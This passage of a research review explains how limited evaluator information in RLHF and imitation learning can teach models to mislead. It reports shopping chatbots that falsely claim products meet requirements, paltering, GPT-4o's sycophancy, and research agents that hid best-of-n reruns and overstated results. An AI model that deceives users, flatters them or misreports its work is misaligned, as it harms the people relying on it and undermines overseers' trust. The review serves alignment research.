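Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. In this run, reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (The training curves in their appendix show accuracy starting at 36% and ending at 70%.)

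In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the new prompt but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement must have come from the story. But they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the fall in accuracy in the original setup. Either the newer model or the reasoning step also made a difference, and they did not test which.

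Their definition is also stricter than the original claim, because it requires correctness to fall. Wen and colleagues reported only that approval rose out of proportion to correctness. A reward that climbs while accuracy stays near chance fits that description fairly well. Nobody showed the new model's wrong answers to people, so we don't know whether people would have found them more convincing.

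The first author, Jiaxin Wen, replied that the limits on information were deliberate. Wen said that human judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole story either, that real evaluators rarely have time to check a long source, and that popular training software often truncates inputs. Chandna and colleagues answer that the earlier judges had other aids for telling whether an argument was correct, and say they would treat both limits as major bugs in a real training pipeline.

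The reply is reasonable about the evaluator, since nobody reads 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, and a reward model trained on hurried judgments would reproduce their errors. But the evaluator's lack of time doesn't justify withholding the story from the policy.

Much of the original experiment has not been retested. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point rise. They expect the same problems there, since that reward model did not receive the story either. A single run took about three days on eight high-end processors, which limited what they could do.

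They did not retrain the programming model either, though they found that its inputs were cut off in roughly a third of cases. Its programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Still, most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the paper disclosed that the reward used only two easy tests. The programming result therefore looks less vulnerable than the one for questions, although it depends on only ten evaluators and has weaker statistical support (p = 0.049 for the rise in their error rates).

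### What a policy can learn without the answer

Whichever side of the dispute is right, the evaluators did approve those wrong answers. The dispute is about whether a more normal training setup would have produced such persuasive wrong answers.

If 86 to 88% of the questions are unanswerable, a policy that answers all the others correctly and guesses the rest will reach an accuracy of only 56 or 57%. There is little to gain from trying to be right. Suppose, as a simplification, that the training score has two parts:

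M = w × (probability of a correct answer) + persuasiveness

For a question the policy cannot answer, the probability is one half whatever it does. The first term is then the same for every response, so training can improve only the second. If the reward model cannot recognise a correct answer, w is close to zero and the first term is negligible. A policy that knows the answer then gains almost nothing from giving it, except to the extent that true answers are easier to defend.

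| | The reward model has the story | The reward model lacks the story |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has the story | It can score higher by being right | It can be right, but gains only if the truth is easier to defend |
| The policy lacks the story | It would gain from being right, but cannot find the answer | It can score higher only by being more persuasive |

For most questions, the original experiment belongs in the bottom right cell. The repaired version belongs in the top left, and the further run, which used a newer model, belongs in the bottom right again. None of them tested the top right cell, in which the system knows more than whoever scores it. Lang and colleagues' theory is mainly about that case, which probably matters most for capable systems. So the repaired run shows that training can work well when both sides have the text, but it doesn't show what happens when only the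 system has it. Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment provides much evidence of how strong the effect is in practice.

### A shopping assistant and its customers

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting in which the system has more information than the person it advises. A chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, which the customer cannot see. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Sometimes the table leaves a feature unspecified.

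They score the true value of a purchase, U, as follows:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- U = −1 if the product does not meet the requirement;
- otherwise, U = (lowest price of any product that meets it) / (price paid).

Suppose two televisions have 8K resolution, one at $1,438 and one at $1,860. Buying the cheaper one is worth 1, buying the more expensive one is worth 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77, and buying a television without 8K is worth −1.

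In the standard version of the experiment, customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, before they could find out what they had bought. As training went on, their ratings rose while their true utility fell. For a Llama 2 model trained with a separate reward model, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. Since no purchase can be worth less than −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement. With direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, the figures were 0.95 and −0.51. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

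In one conversation, the chatbot correctly named the two televisions with 8K resolution. It then recommended a third television as the cheapest with 8K, although the table did not give its resolution. The customer bought it for $1,010.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated these customers, making the purchases and supplying the feedback used in training. To check the simulation, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model preferred the same shop as the majority of people in all ten, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would not be very surprising even if the true rate of agreement were only 75%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a policy learns from such ratings than of how often real customers would give them.

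### Ratings after the outcome

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to have customers rate the chatbot only after they have chosen a product and learned whether it meets the requirement. Making people live with bad purchases to collect training data would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a language model simulates the outcome. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

To see why this might help, let s stand for the possible facts about the products, and U(s) for the value of the customer's purchase if s is true. A customer who rates the chatbot straight away has to predict this value:

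value in foresight = the sum over all s of b(s | conversation) × U(s)

Here b is what the customer believes after the conversation. The formula has the same form as the observed return G_obs, with the conversation in place of the log file. The chatbot can raise the result by helping the customer buy a better product, or by making the customer believe that a bad one is good. In hindsight, the value becomes

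value in hindsight = the sum over all s of q(s) × U(s)

where q comes from the model that simulates the outcome. As long as that model does not see the conversation, nothing that the chatbot says can change q. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but it no longer gains from a false description.

The simulated outcomes can therefore contain errors without rewarding the chatbot for lying. Liang and colleagues tested this by simulating the outcomes with the chatbot's own small model instead of the large one. Average utility after training was 0.12 with the small model and 0.18 with the large one, compared with −0.71 without hindsight. Satisfaction was lower than before, at 0.49 and 0.41 respectively.

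Liang and colleagues consider outcomes that unfold over time, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. They prove that if the rewards at each step differ by at most 1, stopping after N steps can change the comparison of two outcomes by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, so a short look ahead may not be enough when the harm comes late.

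Liang and colleagues then tested the method with 200 participants. Each participant used a chatbot trained in one of the two ways across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
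| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The regret rate measures how often people regretted their decision, not how much true value they lost. The immediate ratings were practically the same, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. People's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done when they used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47), but it did when they used the other chatbot (p = 0.0005).

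This is good evidence that the difference in training matters to real people, at least in this task. It is weaker evidence about RLHF with real raters, because simulated customers provided the training feedback for both chatbots. The participants also received their requirements from the experimenters, could ask only about the required feature or the price, and read replies that the chatbots had generated beforehand.

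Hindsight also left part of the problem unsolved. In one scenario, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight named only the $950 model and described it as the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it, and would have found that the racks did adjust. The purchase was worth 770/950, or about 0.81, but the customer could not tell from the outcome that a cheaper dishwasher would have done as well. Liang and colleagues also tried showing customers the full information about all the products, which reveals the cheaper option in a simulation but would rarely be possible after a real purchase.

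### What the chatbot claims and what it predicts

A chatbot that gives false information may no longer have the right information, or it may have it and not use it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, returned to the shopping assistant to find out which. They varied the chatbot's table so that the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product.

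Before training on immediate ratings, a Llama 3 model claimed that the feature was present in 11.8% of the cases where it was absent and 20.9% of those where it was unspecified. After training, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%, while the figure for cases where the feature was present rose from 87.5% to 97.8%. Customers therefore learned much less from being told that a product had the feature, because the chatbot now said so most of the time in all three cases.

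To compare these claims with what the model had internally, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then defined an index of indifference to truth:

index = 1 − |correlation between the probability and the claim|

The paper takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. An index near 0 means that the model's claims closely track its own probabilities, even if the claims consistently contradict them. An index near 1 means that the claims are nearly unrelated to those probabilities. Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

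*Machine Bullshit* concludes that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. This fits the idea that evaluators who cannot check a claim reward it whether or not it is accurate. The measure is rough, though, because a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect the information it uses in a conversation. A high index also doesn't require any attitude towards truth, since a model that had simply learned to say yes would score high too.

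The researchers also looked for "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Paltering became 57.8 points more common after training. It also became more harmful, as the associated loss of utility rose from 0.49 to 0.89, more than the loss from claims without evidence. Checking individual facts could miss paltering, because each sentence might be true.

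The effect was much smaller outside the shop setting. Across a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 different kinds of assistant, paltering and the other misleading forms of speech rose by about 8 to 10 points. Another language model classified these responses. Its classifications matched those of the majority of human judges 70 to 90% of the time, but the judges often disagreed with each other.

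### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of public chatbots can also learn from their users, as OpenAI did on a large scale when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this happened.

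The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy directly. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

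The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Like the training, the A/B tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They also used direct comparisons and patterns of use, but they were poorly suited to detecting a fault in the clicks. A user who clicks has seen the answer but not the results of following it, like the customer who rates the shopping assistant before the purchase arrives.

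But OpenAI's account is not an experiment and does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes. The company also described its explanation as an early assessment. An information gap may be only part of the explanation, because some people enjoy flattery even when they recognise it. As Chandna and colleagues point out, learning from users differs from learning from paid annotators, so the episode doesn't settle how much ordinary RLHF misleads its evaluators. It does show that a model can do well on several tests and still behave in a way that leads its developer to withdraw it within days.

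### Research reports that overstate their results

As AI agents take on longer tasks, people increasingly have to judge the work from the agent's own report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which such reports were misleading. Two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method that human researchers had developed and neither agent had seen.

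Neither agent's method came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The agents nevertheless implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded.

Part of the apparent improvement came from repeatedly running almost identical experiments and reporting the best results. Even a useless method will look good after enough attempts. If each result varies around zero in a bell curve, the best of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. According to their logs, both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). In its report, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only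 in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol did not mention them in its report at all.

Both reports also overstated how original the methods were. Owen and Bye note that the descriptions, though not directly untrue, left out that the methods did little, were already known, or both. This is close to what *Machine Bullshit* calls paltering. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by building on the human method, which it had probably memorised from its training data. Its report did not mention the source.

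These results show how much an evaluator's verdict can depend on access to the work behind a report. Epoch's researchers could read the logs and examine the experiments, and they had to check every result before they could tell what the agents had achieved. The results don't show that training on human approval caused the overstatement, because Epoch did not compare the agents with versions trained differently. Owen and Bye also leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or merely incoherent.

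## What human feedback can reveal when its limits are known

Epoch's researchers could correct the agents' reports because they had the logs. Evaluators often have much less information, but a designer may still know what the evaluators saw and roughly what they concluded from it. The people who rated a robot hand highly when it was only in front of a ball were approving of the grasp they thought they saw. Lang and Forré point out that a designer who knows this can treat the ratings as approval of grasping and reward grasping from then on. The extent of such a correction depends on how much information about the true returns the feedback still contains.

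### A correction that works

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. When an evaluator sees everything, their comparisons make the return function identifiable up to a constant. When the evaluator sees only part of what happens, standard RLHF fails partly because it uses the wrong formula, which a designer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can correct.

Lang and colleagues give an example with two actions, worth −1 and 2. The evaluator sees only a signal, which indicates the right action two thirds of the time. They know how reliable the signal is, and before seeing it they consider both actions equally likely. A signal for the first action is therefore worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0 to them, and a signal for the second is worth 1. Their choices suggest a gap of 1 between the actions, although the true gap is 3. A designer who knows the reliability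 can solve

2/3 × x + 1/3 × y = 0

1/3 × x + 2/3 × y = 1

and recover x = −1 and y = 2. (Strictly, the choices reveal only that the right-hand sides differ by 1, so the designer recovers the returns up to a constant.)

### What the evaluator's beliefs average away

This worked because there were two signals for two unknown returns. Suppose instead that outcomes a and b always produce the same log, while a third outcome, c, produces a different one. When the evaluator sees the shared log, they assign probability 1/4 to a and 3/4 to b. The true returns are 8 for a, 4 for b and 7 for c, and the agent can reliably cause whichever outcome it chooses.

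The evaluator values the shared log at 1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × 4 = 5, and so prefers c by 2. However many comparisons the evaluator makes, the designer learns only that the weighted average of a and b is 2 below c. With c fixed at 7, many pairs of values for a and b fit equally well.

| Return inferred for a | Return inferred for b | Weighted average | What the agent then chooses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
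| 8 | 4 | 5 | a | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | c | 1 |
| −4 | 8 | 5 | b | 4 |

Standard RLHF gives both outcomes the value of their shared log, as in the second row. A corrected method could arrive at the values in any of the three rows, so it could do worse than standard RLHF. Lang and colleagues construct a similar case, in which standard RLHF finds the best action but a worse action scores higher under some of the returns that fit the feedback.

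Their Theorem 5.2 describes the general situation. Let B be a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of states, containing the evaluator's beliefs. Multiplying B by the return function G gives the value the evaluator expects from each observation. Let Γ be the matrix that adds up the rewards of states to give the returns of sequences. Another return function G̃ predicts exactly the same choices as G if and only if

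G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant. The kernel of B (ker B) contains the functions that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation. The image of Γ (im Γ) contains the functions that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity. In the example above, the ambiguity consists of the functions that add 3t to the return of a and subtract t from the return of b, for any number t.

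The proof resembles the argument for full observation. Because the choice curve has an inverse, the choices determine B × G up to a constant. If G̃ also fits the choices, B × (G̃ − G) is a constant, c. Each row of B adds up to one, so B leaves constants unchanged, and B × (G̃ − G − c) = 0. Therefore G̃ − G − c lies in the kernel of B. It also lies in the image of Γ, because G, G̃ and the constant can all come from state rewards.

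The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity altogether. In the NumPy example from earlier, a silent success leaves the same log as stopping after Python. But the evaluator can recognise three other sequences: doing nothing, failing to install NumPy without Python, and failing to install it after Python. Since returns are sums of state rewards,

stopping after Python = failing after Python − failing without Python + doing nothing

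The designer can work out the return of stopping from this equation, and then use the average to work out the return of a silent success. The designer can't do this in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The feedback therefore reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success.

### Testing the correction

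Lang and colleagues tested the idea on the two installation examples. They gave standard RLHF and a corrected version the exact choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator. The corrected version also received the evaluator's belief matrix, and it fitted rewards to what the evaluator would have believed rather than to what had happened. In the table, as before, p is the chance of success, h is the evaluator's suspicion and t is their trust.

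| Setting | Standard RLHF | Corrected method | Best policy | Regret, standard and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Hidden attempt | Hidden attempt | Open attempt | 0.5, 0.5 |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Open attempt | Stop | Stop | 3.5, 0 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, t = 0.9 | Stop | Default logging | Default logging | 2, 0 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, t = 0.1 | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging | 0.5, 0 |

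The corrected method found the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first row because the feedback is ambiguous about successful installations. The feedback can't rule out a learned reward for a hidden success that is more than 1 above the reward for an open one, and with such a reward, hiding errors looks like the better policy.

The second row has the same ambiguity, yet the method chose correctly. Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck, since the feedback did not rule out rewards that would have led to a worse choice. The theorem therefore applies only to the two NumPy successes. In the test, the designer also knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

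Real designers would have to estimate those beliefs. Theorem 5.4 shows that small mistakes are tolerable if there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix is wrong by at most a small amount ρ, then

size of the error in G ≤ ρ × (size of G) × Q

where Q depends on the true beliefs and grows as outcomes become harder for the evaluator to tell apart. The estimated value of any policy is wrong by no more than this bound, so the regret is at most twice the bound.

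The earlier example with two signals shows how much Q can matter. If the signal is right two thirds of the time and the designer assumes 70%, the inferred gap is 2.5 instead of 3, which does little harm. If the signal is right 51% of the time and the designer assumes 52%, the inferred gap is only 1.5. With an assumption of 49%, it is −3, and the designer ranks the actions the wrong way round. (The theorem does not cover this last error, which is too large for such a weak signal.)

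### Beliefs about features

Nobody could write down a belief matrix for every possible history of a computer, so a practical correction would have to use something simpler, such as Lang and Forré's model of an evaluator's beliefs about features. This model includes the true strength of each feature in each behaviour, the strength the evaluator believes it has in each observation, and any limits on what the evaluator could value. The designer knows all of this and has to infer how much the evaluator values each feature.

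A model is complete if every change to the feature values that leaves all marks unchanged also leaves all true returns unchanged. A complete model has no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the true features of every behaviour are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believes they see across the observations.

In one example, an evaluator reviews four pieces of code and misses the vulnerability in one of them. They never think they have seen a vulnerability, so their marks contain no information about how bad one is. Even a reward that favours vulnerabilities would fit the marks perfectly. The evaluator then reviews a fifth piece of code, as valid as the one with the missed vulnerability, and notices its vulnerability. If validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −6, the earlier piece gets a mark of 2 and the fifth gets −4. The designer can infer the −6 from the difference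 and correct the earlier mark to −4.

The evaluator does not have to notice every fault, but they have to notice each kind at least sometimes. Prior knowledge of the evaluator's values can fill some gaps. To make the correction, the designer still needs a way to detect the faults the evaluator missed, because the designer has to know which code to apply the −6 to.

Lang and Forré propose using a capable AI model for this. Its internal features can differ from the evaluator's, as long as a linear translation exists that also preserves what the evaluator believes. A second version of the model would represent the evaluator's understanding. It might be the same model given only the evaluator's observations, the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version from training. The designer would fit a linear reward on the second version's internal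 representation of what the evaluator saw, then apply it to the first version's representation of what happened.

They have not tested this proposal, and they consider the simulation of the evaluator its most speculative part. A model may imitate a person's answers while its internal representations still contain the facts the person missed. The theory also assumes that evaluators give numerical scores. If evaluators make comparisons instead, the theory needs a further condition that the representations of current models typically don't meet.

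### When a difference is hard to notice

Even when all the evidence is in front of an evaluator, they may not have the time or attention to find what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the usual formula for choices:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = η + β × Δ

Here P is the chance of choosing the first option, and Δ is how much better that option would look than the second after careful thought. The multiplier β measures how strongly that difference affects the choice, and it can vary between comparisons. The term η covers habits such as a preference for familiar formats.

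A nearly even split can mean that two options are alike or that an important difference is hard to see. With η = 0, people choose the better option 55% of the time both when the reward difference is 0.2 with full attention (β = 1) and when it is 4 with β = 0.05. Standard RLHF would infer a difference of 0.2 in both cases, although the second could involve a fluent answer with a serious hidden error. Collecting more votes wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Xing proves that if the designer doesn't know η, any set of rewards can fit the choices, even if β is known.

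Knowing both β and η would solve this problem (unless β is zero), but inattention would still increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose β is known and η is zero. When β × Δ is 0.2, a designer needs at least 81 comparisons to identify the better of two options with at most a 5% chance of error. If attention falls to a tenth of its original level, with Δ unchanged, the minimum rises to 8,100.

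Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious only next to B. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the standard reward model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B first.

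The standard model gives each option a single score, so the log odds around any loop of comparisons should add up to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes about 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. No set of scores could account for about 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The discrepancy is small but probably real. Pooling votes from different people and on different questions can produce the same pattern, so, as Xing acknowledges, the result does not show that attention is the cause.

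### When the learner does not know who is rating

When votes from different raters are pooled, the learning algorithm lacks information that the raters have. Each rater knows what they want, but the algorithm has no record of which kind of rater cast each vote. Lang and colleagues describe work by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) on this problem as a complement to their own, because in their own work the evaluator is the one missing information.

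Combining votes from raters who disagree can mislead a reward model. Suppose 75% of raters prefer A by 1 point, while the other 25% prefer B by 5 points. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second group less than 1% of the time. A wins 55% of all votes, so the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher than B. But B is better by 0.5 points on average, if the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. The minority's strong preference has little effect because raters who already choose B 99% of the time can hardly choose it more often.

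A designer who knew only the 55% could not tell this case from the two cases of attention above, but the remedy is different. If the designer recorded each rater's group, they could recover the gaps of 1 and 5 separately, without any theory of what raters believe. The system could then give A to the first group and B to the second, which would be better for both than a single answer.

### Asking the system what the evaluator cannot see

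Developers can try to show evaluators what they miss instead of modelling it. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing expensive ratings based on full observations with cheap ones based on partial observations. They also discuss letting the evaluator question the system. Christiano and colleagues proposed this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it represents about the world when its ordinary outputs leave something out. If the answers were truthful, developers would not need to correct for what the evaluator could not see. But they would then have to interpret the model's representations, rather than the evaluator's beliefs, and translate them into human concepts.

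It is difficult to train a model to answer truthfully when nobody can check all of its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the two possible results as a "direct translator" and a "human simulator". A direct translator reports what the model represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence. If asked whether a hidden installation failed, a direct translator would say yes, while a human simulator would answer as someone reading the log would. The two agree whenever the evaluator's conclusion is correct. If the evaluator is correct on every training question, both get the same score, just as several return functions fitted the same comparisons.

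Lang and colleagues called the problem unsolved in 2024, and later work has made partial progress. One line of research looks for the knowledge inside the model. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises tests on "quirky" language models, which were trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could often still recover the right answer. Other researchers trained models to use a secret while denying they knew it, and compared methods for extracting it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) reports a method that identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive.

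These results show that models often contain correct information that they don't express. But tests with quirky or secret-keeping models work because the researchers already know the right answer. To oversee very capable systems, the same methods would have to work where no person knows the answer, which is much harder to test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, still treats the problem as open. It proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model generalising correctly to a level of oversight that was absent from its training.

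Accurate information helps only if the evaluator acts on it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that has detected a damaged shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. She values a safe retrieval at 430 and a dangerous one at −840, so going ahead looks worth 49 on average. If the robot asks her to review its plan, she will still approve it unless she takes the request as a sign of danger.

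## When the teacher knows more than the learner

In each round, a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes, each equally likely. A teacher who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A learner watches many rounds and then has to play without this knowledge. It could give up 0.1 to ask where the prize is, which would leave it with 0.9. But the teacher never needs to ask, so the learner never sees anyone do it. It sees the teacher open box 1 in half the rounds and box 2 in the other half. If it reproduces these frequencies, it earns 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0.4 compared with asking.

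The usual training score for imitation measures how probable the learner makes the teacher's actions. By this measure, the learner does best by opening a box at random. Always asking first scores worst, because it gives the teacher's first move a probability of zero. This happens even though the teacher makes no mistakes and hides nothing on purpose, and more demonstrations would not change it.

### Averaging over what is hidden

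Weihs and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let s be the full situation, o the part of it that the learner observes, and T(a | s) the probability that the teacher takes action a. Training chooses the learner's probabilities, L(a | o), to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −(the sum over all a of T(a | s) × ln L(a | o))

The learner has to use the same probabilities in all situations that look alike to it. Within such a group, only the teacher's average behaviour affects the loss, and the loss is smallest when the learner matches that average:

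L(a | o) = the average of T(a | s) over all situations s that look like o

The proof already assumes that the learner can represent any policy based on its observations, so a larger network would not help.

The policy the learner copies can be a poor one even for someone who knows as little as the learner. Suppose the prize is in box 1 in 70% of rounds. The imitator then opens box 1 in 70% of rounds and finds the prize 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always opening box 1 would find it 70% of the time.

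The loss of value can grow in tasks with several steps. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the learner can see only a short distance. A sensible learner would walk to one end and turn back if the goal was not there. But because the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, an imitator steps left or right at random until it sees an end. With ten cells on each side of the start and a view of one cell, the sensible policy takes 19 steps on average to reach the goal, and the imitator takes 91.

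Developers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which may not repair such a policy, though in principle it could. Weihs and colleagues give another example, with four doors. Door 1 hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code that never changes. One of the other three, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and the remaining two hide a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it. The imitator opens one of the three at random and loses 2/3 on average. To do better, it would have to unlearn this habit and then enter the right code by chance. Weihs and colleagues conclude that starting with imitation is worse than skipping it in this example.

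### Taking one's own guess as evidence

A learner can also draw a false conclusion from its own guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows this with the two boxes, without the option of asking. A model that has watched the teacher predicts that whichever box the player opens will contain the prize, which is correct as long as the teacher is playing. When the model plays, it picks a box at random, and its choice enters the history in the same form as the teacher's choices. The model then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

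Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. If the teacher acted, the correct way to update the probability of θ is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is there because the teacher knew θ, so the choice itself is a clue. If the learner acted without knowing θ, its choice is no clue, and the factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

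The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, meaning the learner set it independently of θ. The learner can still learn from the result.

One of their examples shows how much the extra factor can matter. A machine has five levers. The best pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The teacher knows which is best but is a little erratic, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The learner starts with a probability of 20% for each lever, pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the teacher's choice, the pull counts six to one in favour of lever 3 and the missing payout three to one against, so the probability that lever 3 is best rises to 33%. If it treats the pull as an intervention, only the missing payout counts, and the probability falls to 8%.

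Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty pulls for each method. The learner that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two of the three. The learner that treated them as interventions explored more and was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of every run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the results match the formulas' predictions.

A language model could make the same mistake, because everything it has already written becomes context for what it writes next. People who say what is on a menu have usually seen it, so a model that has made up a dish may continue as if someone had checked the menu. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it. They expect the effect to be small when the conversation contains much evidence about the hidden facts, and they did not test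 it on a language model.

### When imitation can still work

A teacher's extra information causes a problem in some cases but not others. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) considers a program that learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not their brake lights, which the human drivers used. In a simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1, and the right action depends on both the traffic and the brake light of the car in front. The drivers always act correctly and earn 1. Given the traffic alone, their actions look like coin tosses, so a program that reproduces this pattern perfectly earns 0.5 on average.

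A learner can sometimes imitate a teacher who hears things it can't. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an example in which a driver reacts to car horns and the learner has no microphone. Whether a horn sounds depends on the cars in front, behind and to the side. With cameras facing all these directions, the learner can reproduce the driver's decisions exactly and earn 1. Without the side cameras, no policy earns more than 0.5.

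Zhang and colleagues give a condition that separates such cases. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to everything it directly affects, then delete the arrows that leave the action. The learner can match the teacher's performance if and only if it observes some set of quantities, none of them consequences of the action, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome. It then copies how often the teacher took each action given those quantities. (A path is normally blocked if the set includes a quantity along it. Where two arrows on the path meet head to head, the path is blocked unless the set includes that quantity or something it affects.)

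In the highway example, one path leads from the action back to the brake light and then to the outcome, and the learner observes nothing that can block it. In the horn example, every such path runs through the positions of the other cars, so imitation works with full camera coverage. Imitation would also work if brake lights influenced drivers but did not affect the outcome. The learner could not predict what a driver would do on a given occasion, but it would do as well as the drivers on average.

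*RAIL* (2026) gives a simpler condition: the teacher's action does not depend on the teacher's observations once the learner's are known. This is enough to remove the gap, but the harmless brake lights show that it is not always necessary.

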